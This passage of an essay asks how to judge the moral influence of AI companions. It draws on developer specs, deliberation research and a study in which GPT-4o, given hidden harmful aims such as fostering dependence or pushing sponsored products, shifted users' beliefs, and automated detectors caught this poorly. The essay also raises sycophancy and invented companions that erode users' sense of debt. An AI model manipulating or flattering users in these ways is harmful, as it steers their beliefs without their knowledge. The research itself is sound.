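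The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Those who were still using the characters intensively, for companionship or to share personal matters, spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. The study did not assign anyone to use a companion, so loneliness may have been a cause of heavy use as much as a result. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, and they may have fared differently.

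No published trial seems to have assigned people to AI companions or assistants with different moral attitudes for several months and then measured the users' values or how they treated others. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on prolonged use of AI and recommends established questionnaires for measuring people's values, but the controlled trials it describes measured outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy, dependence and satisfaction with relationships. Kirk and colleagues had about 2,000 people talk to different characters every weekday for a month, so a future trial of that kind could easily include a values questionnaire. Measuring how participants treat others would be harder, because researchers would have to ask other people, such as a friend whom a participant owed money.

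## Telling good moral influence from bad

Suppose a long trial found that an AI companion had made its users less willing to lend money to relatives. They might have become less generous, or they might have learned to stop paying a brother's gambling debts. A questionnaire could record the same change in both cases, so a critic needs another standard to decide whether the influence was good. The critic could judge the values the character teaches, how it changes people's minds, or the motive behind the influence.

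### Judging the values

The most direct standard is that influence is good if it moves people towards good values. This standard works well for the unpaid loan, because almost everyone thinks people should repay their friends. It is harder to apply to everything a character might teach, because somebody has to decide which values are good. Two leading developers have published their answers.

Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* examines the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. The initiative that the constitution encourages Claude to take is mostly for the user's benefit, such as volunteering facts the user would want to know. Claude must also consider harm to other people, "like a contractor who builds what their clients want" without breaking safety codes. The friend who lent the rent money is one of those other people, so a character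 that followed the constitution would not sneer at him. But Forethought points out that the contractor comparison may only cover what Claude should refuse. It is less clear whether Claude should bring up the loan when the man has only asked for help wording a text message.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces them: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes paying attention to the circumstances of everyone affected. Both values give a companion some reason to mention the loan,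 since the man can't choose well if he has forgotten why his friend is annoyed, and the friend is affected too.

These are aims, and neither company's models fully achieve them. OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec (凤凰网, *OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026, citing Reuters). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). Quarrels between friends are often difficult cases, but he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

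OpenAI also doesn't want its models to act on their own view of what is good for society. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which concerns the earlier version of the Spec, argues that a model doing so would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without first demanding an ethical justification. But Forethought quotes a passage from the earlier Spec that tells the model to assume, unless it has evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for kindness and truth. Another passage forbids steering users, including through selective emphasis or omission. By that rule, a companion that discusses the quarrel every evening and never mentions the loan may be steering the man even if it never criticizes his friend.

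### Prosocial drives and the people who choose them

In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill defends something between a moral teacher and a tool. One extreme is an AI like a hammer, which works equally well on a nail and on somebody's head. The other is an AI that has its own goals and helps people only when it feels like it. MacAskill wants AI systems to have some prosocial drives, which are tendencies to benefit people other than the user, but not to promote "a particular moral view". He thinks it would be a mistake for an AI to tell users that Kant's moral theory is true, but not to help them reflect on their own values.

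He lists four ways an AI could answer someone who asks for moral advice. It could tell the user to look into their heart, decline because it is only an AI, set out the existing arguments, or work through the considerations with the user. He thinks all four would sell about equally well but could leave people with quite different views. The first two answers would not be neutral for the man with the unpaid rent, even though they look neutral. The man already feels wronged, and he would probably still feel wronged after looking into his heart.

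Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative research note, contains draft instructions for this kind of adviser. The AI should answer the question and then raise any important moral consideration openly, with a phrase such as "One thing that I'll flag separately". In one scenario, an aide asks which health bills to prioritise for a senator who wants to pass laws and please voters. The ideal reply recommends the bills that fit those aims, then mentions a pandemic preparedness bill that doesn't fit them but could matter enormously, and returns to the aide's question. If the AI disagrees with a user, it should say so once, give its reason and move on.

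A companion could follow the same instructions by polishing the man's text message and then remarking that it doesn't mention the money. Under the draft, the AI should also hold back if the user would find the remark preachy, which the man very likely would. Taken alone, that exception would keep the companion quiet in exactly the conversations where it should speak. A better test elsewhere in the draft is whether the user would thank the adviser for a challenge, either now or in hindsight. If the friendship survives, the man might well be grateful in a year.

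Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill, objects that many people find the idea creepy. They may accept a gentle push from an AI whose makers share their values, but would be disturbed by the same push from one whose makers hold very different values. Wiblin and MacAskill agree that a handful of people at a few companies are choosing values that will reach millions of users.

Forethought offers two remedies. Companies should give their AIs only uncontroversial drives, so an AI should not look for opportunities to expand or restrict access to abortion. They should also publish the drives and let outsiders check them. To decide what is uncontroversial, a company could ask what users would collectively want from its models in all situations, including when somebody else is the user. This question is useful for the loan. The man may prefer a companion that takes his side when he owes money, but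 if he had lent the money, he would presumably want the borrower's companion to mention the debt.

Some values are far more controversial than others. One reader of the essay commented that no social drive is uncontroversial, because all ethical constraints are controversial. That is true if one objector is enough to make a value controversial, but people disagree deeply about abortion and hardly at all about whether a loan gives the borrower a reason to pay. They do disagree about how soon he must pay if he has lost his job, or how often his friend may ask for the money. The values standard therefore supports a companion that treats the loan as a reason to pay, but not one that orders the man to pay by Friday.

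MacAskill also takes seriously the argument that an AI with no vision of the good would be safer, because it would have no reason to seek power. Forethought responds by favouring narrow habits over broad goals, and by ranking those habits below honesty and human control. Asking how the other person sees a quarrel seems to be such a habit. A goal of making everybody more honest about money would be riskier and would annoy people more.

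### Judging the process

People who disagree about which values an AI should teach may still agree on a fair way to change somebody's mind. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polling as its model of a fair process. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this method in the 1980s. The organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions on some policies and give them balanced briefing material. The citizens discuss the policies in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then give their opinions again. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider a question properly.

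Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals concerned taxes and benefits, voting, climate and energy, and how chatbots should behave. The researchers randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three-quarters discussed a policy topic with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. Nobody had instructed the models to persuade people.

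About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots, counting movement in either direction. Support for proposals tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. The travel group showed no clear sign of this, so the pattern came from discussing the policies and not just from using a chatbot. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although people liked some much more than others.

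Less encouragingly, people's opinions were further apart after the conversations with AI. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on those about chatbots, whereas the deliberative polls had reduced it by 0.13. The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations with AI left it about the same.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Two people rate a proposal at 4 and 6, an average of 5. After a deliberative poll they might rate it at 5 and 6, and after separate conversations with an AI at 3 and 8. The average rises to 5.5 in both cases, but the gap between their ratings narrows from 2 points to 1 after the poll and widens to 5 after the AI conversations.

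Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the difference, since an AI may agree with its user more readily than a stranger with opposing politics would, but they stress that their data do not confirm this. The evidence for the spread itself is also weaker than it looks, because the increase was not significantly larger than in the group that talked about travel. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time.

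Hewitt and colleagues add several warnings about the standard. No process is free of bias, and experts still have to choose what goes into the briefing material. The ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the participants were American. Polls go out of date, so the researchers left out subjects such as immigration, where the relevant facts had changed. An AI might also give people better information than a deliberative poll did, in which case it would be wrong to penalise it for moving their views in a different direction. The researchers therefore advise companies not to train models to score well on the benchmark. They recommend looking closely at any large difference, especially one that benefits the company.

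The benchmark is also limited as a test of moral influence in general because it compares where people's opinions ended up, not how they got there. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that an AI may shape beliefs quite differently from a group discussion even when the results are similar. If the companion frightened the man into repaying by hinting that his friend would sue, he would reach the same conclusion that he might have reached through a fair discussion. A critic who cares about the process must also read the conversation to check whether the companion gave the man true information, presented both sides, and left him able to disagree.

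Nobody has run a deliberative poll on whether friends who want their money back are petty, but somebody could run a small one. They could recruit people who had lent money and people who had borrowed it, show them both men's accounts of the quarrel, and let them discuss it. If the discussion led most participants to take the loan more seriously, while the companion led borrowers to take it less seriously, that would be good evidence against the companion.

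A fair discussion can still teach a bad lesson, particularly about people who are not there. A meeting of slaveholders could have given every member an equal chance to speak, heard from experts on both sides of a question about running a plantation, and still reached monstrous conclusions. Judging the process is therefore a poor substitute for judging the values when right and wrong are that clear.

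### Judging the motive

People often object to influence because of the motives behind it. Advice to buy a mattress seems worse once the buyer learns that the adviser was on commission, even if the mattress is comfortable. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studies hidden incentives of this kind as part of a project called PUPPET. Drawing on philosophical work, it defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in people's beliefs, desires or emotions and steers them away from rational thinking. It treats whether a given case of manipulation is wrong as a separate question, which depends on who benefits, how vulnerable the user is, and whether the user can undo the result.

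The participants were 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each person chose an everyday problem, such as one about money, health or a relationship, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100. They then discussed the problem with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges and rated the belief again. In about two-thirds of the conversations, the model had a hidden aim. Some aims were harmful, such as making a lonely user depend on the model or steering a shopper towards sponsored products. Others were their prosocial counterparts, such as encouraging the user to seek support from real people or pointing out cheaper options.

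| Hidden aim | Average movement without a user profile | Average movement with a user profile |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 9.70 | 10.38 |
| **Prosocial** | −2.77 | −0.36 |
| **None** | 3.45 | −0.50 |

In the first two rows, a positive number means that people moved towards the hidden aim. People moved about ten points towards harmful aims but showed no clear movement towards prosocial ones. Giving the model a profile of the user, with details such as age, values and personality, made no clear difference.

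Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had more room to change people's beliefs when its aims were harmful, because it was pushing them towards beliefs they initially resisted. When its aims were prosocial, it was pushing them towards beliefs they already held, and someone who rates the importance of seeing friends at 90 can only move up by 10. The results therefore don't show that bad motives make an AI more persuasive. Participants also saw only the model's words, not its motive, and the same words would presumably have had the same effect if the model had produced them for a different reason.

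The experiment shows that a company could give an AI a concealed aim and change some people's beliefs in a single sitting. The conversations were about low-stakes problems, and the researchers measured reported beliefs, not behavior. Shen and colleagues point out that manipulation in real life may develop over many conversations with an AI that remembers its user, so the experiment may understate what an AI companion could do.

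A developer's motive doesn't reliably show whether an AI companion's moral influence is good. Suppose a payments company has its companion urge people to repay their friends because the company takes a fee on every transfer. A user then repays his friend through the company's app. The company's motive was greedy and concealed, but the advice was right, and the friend has his rent money. A developer who sincerely believes that lending ruins friendships, and has no hidden motive, could still teach a bad lesson by training a companion to tell borrowers to forget their debts.

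It may also be hard to find a motive behind a particular attitude. A company that trains its companion on users' ratings may have wanted only satisfied customers, and the companion's contempt for creditors may be an accident. Some companies make promises about their motives. OpenAI's explanation of the earlier Spec refers to a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. An outsider can't confirm this by reading replies, since a reply that keeps a user talking may also be helpful.

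Motive is more useful for deciding whom to blame and which conversations to examine. If a company earns more when users come back every evening, a critic should look closely at conversations in which a user mentions making up with a friend or cancelling a subscription. A companion that becomes more scornful of the friend at those moments serves the company's interest, whether or not anyone planned it.

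A critic can simply judge the value an AI teaches when nearly everybody agrees about it, for example that a loan creates some obligation. If informed people disagree, as they do about abortion or a basic income, it is better to ask whether the AI helped the user think. Many cases involve both kinds of question. The companion has no good excuse for ignoring the loan, but reasonable people may disagree about whether a friend who sends five reminders in a week is being rude.

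### Assessing the companion

A full assessment of the companion would combine critics' methods for studying novels with psychologists' methods for studying readers. The figures in the rest of this section are invented, except two from Shen and colleagues.

With permission from the company and its users, the critic begins by choosing 200 people at random from those who have told the companion that they owe somebody money. The critic takes one conversation from each person, so that a few users who complain every night do not dominate the sample. Twenty of the conversations are role-plays like the one with the swindler, which need separate judgement, so the critic sets them aside, leaving 180.

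Next, two people separately read every conversation to identify the attitudes that the companion itself shows, then compare notes. They don't count replies that merely report the user's opinion. In 112 conversations, the companion disparages the person who lent the money. In 21, it treats the debt as a reason to pay. In the other 47, it does neither, often because the user only wanted help with a message.

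The critic then lists the responses that the companion invites. In all 112 disparaging conversations, the companion invites the user to trust its opinion and to feel contempt for the lender. In most, it also invites the user to feel wronged. About 30 include a joke at the lender's expense. The critic notes these separately because the joke may be a smaller fault.

Whether these responses are merited depends on what happened in each quarrel. In 18 of the 112 conversations, the lender has done something that might deserve contempt, such as threatening the user's sister. In 26, the user has said too little for anyone to tell. In the remaining 68, the lender has only asked for the money back, even by the user's account. Contempt is therefore unmerited in at least 68 conversations, and probably in more, since the critic has heard only the borrower's side. The companion also did not merit the user's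 trust in the 26 unclear cases, because it judged the quarrel when it should have asked the user for more detail.

One person's reading may be biased, so the critic compares it with other people's, a process Booth called coduction. The critic recruits 30 readers. Half have lent money they never got back, and half have owed money for a long time. They all read the same 20 conversations without knowing which company made the companion, and each writes down a judgement before hearing anyone else's. In these written judgements, 19 of the 30 call the companion unfair. After the readers discuss the conversations in small groups, the number rises to 25.

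One of the five who disagree points out that the lender demanded the money at a funeral in a conversation the critic had counted as unfair. The critic moves that case to the group in which contempt might be deserved, leaving 67 counted as unfair. Many more corrections like this would have been a reason to start again. The readers could still share a blind spot, as Booth and his colleagues did when they dismissed Paul Moses. The critic chose people with opposite experiences of debt to reduce that risk.

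The critic has shown that the companion has a bad attitude to people who lend money, but not that it changes anyone. To test whether it does, researchers run a randomised trial in which the control group gets an equally warm companion that asks users how the other person in a quarrel sees it. After six months, 600 people remain in each group. They rate the duty to repay a friend from 0 to 100, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 20.

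Both groups give an average rating of 74 at the start. At the end, the companion's users give 68 and the control group gives 73. Without a control group, the critic would have blamed the companion for the full six-point fall, but one of those points would apparently have been lost anyway. The five-point difference between the groups has a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 7.3 points and an effect size of 0.25. When the researchers overpay everyone and ask for the extra money back, 41% of the companion's users return it, compared with 52% of the control group.

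Once it is clear that the companion has changed its users, the critic can ask whether the change is bad. People who take their own debts less seriously may have become more relaxed about money in general, including money others owe them. To test this, the researchers ask how strongly a friend who had borrowed from the participant would be obliged to repay. The two groups give almost the same answer. The companion's users have relaxed the rule for themselves but not for others, and it is hard to think of a moral view on which that is an improvement.

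This judgement uses the values standard, but the companion also does badly on process, because it usually gave people only one side of the quarrel. The critic knows less about motive. To learn more, they would need to find out what the company rewarded during training, and whether the companion disparages lenders more often when a user talks about leaving. The company's staff deserve more blame if they noticed the pattern and kept it because it was profitable than if they never looked. Either way, they should change it now.

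None of this shows how the companion affected the man with the unpaid rent. An average fall of five points is possible even if he did not change at all. His conversations show that the companion treated his friend unfairly, but we could tell whether it made him worse only by comparing what he did with what he would have done without it, and nobody can run that experiment on one man.

### When the text and the effects disagree

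The companion's remarks and effects were both bad, so it is fairly easy to judge. Two other invented companions show what can happen when only one of the two is bad. The Grumbler insults everyone, including its user, and regards all lenders as vultures. The Comforter is gentle and fair, and usually reminds its users that they owe the money. The researchers test each against the same control companion, with 600 people in each group.

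| | The companion | The Grumbler | The Comforter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conversations that disparage the lender, out of 180** | 112 | 131 | 2 |
| **Conversations that treat the debt as a reason to pay, out of 180** | 21 | 14 | 150 |
| **Rating of one's own duty to repay, compared with the control group** | −5.0 (−7.3 to −2.7) | −0.3 (−2.6 to 2.0) | −4.0 (−6.3 to −1.7) |
| **Rating of other people's duty to repay, compared with the control group** | −0.2 (−2.5 to 2.1) | 0.1 (−2.2 to 2.4) | 0.3 (−2.0 to 2.6) |
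| **Share returning the overpayment, compared with the control group** | −11 points | +1 point | −8 points |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

The Grumbler's text is the nastiest of the three, but its users hardly differ from the control group, perhaps because they learned to ignore it. Its contempt for lenders is still unfair, and it is still a bad adviser unless everyone treats it as a comic act. A critic who judged it only by its effects would miss both faults. The result also doesn't prove that the Grumbler is harmless. The interval includes a fall of 2.6 points, and the average could be close to zero even if the Grumbler harmed a few lonely users who took every word seriously.

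The Comforter is a harder case. The readers find almost nothing wrong with its conversations, yet its users have come to take their own debts less seriously, and fewer of them return money that isn't theirs. The Comforter may be relieving the discomfort that would otherwise have made them pay. It tells a user that he owes the money, he admits that he feels terrible, and it assures him that he is a good person doing his best. He then feels forgiven, although the person he owes hasn't forgiven the debt. Each reply is kind and accurate, but the harm builds up when the same conversation is repeated many times.

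The critic should then return to the transcripts and read one user's conversations in order, instead of one conversation from each user. This may reveal a pattern that the original sample could not have shown, such as the Comforter always reassuring the user before he has decided to do anything. Some readers might call this a bad attitude that the critic had missed, while others might say that the Comforter's values are fine but its habits are harmful. Without settling that disagreement, both groups can recommend that the Comforter ask the user when he plans to pay before it comforts him. The company could then run the trial again to see whether the change worked.

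Mismatches like these probably occur in real conversations too. Shen and colleagues tested existing methods for detecting manipulation and found that none correlated well with how much people's beliefs had changed. Language models asked to predict the change from the transcript did better, but the best correlation was 0.46, so the predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between people. A company that relies on automated tools to detect harmful influence would therefore miss many users whose beliefs had changed and flag others who were unaffected.

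Before the trial, a reasonably prudent person might not have foreseen that a kind and truthful companion would make people slower to pay their debts. The results make that harm foreseeable, so the company would also have less of an excuse if it chose to leave the Comforter as it is.
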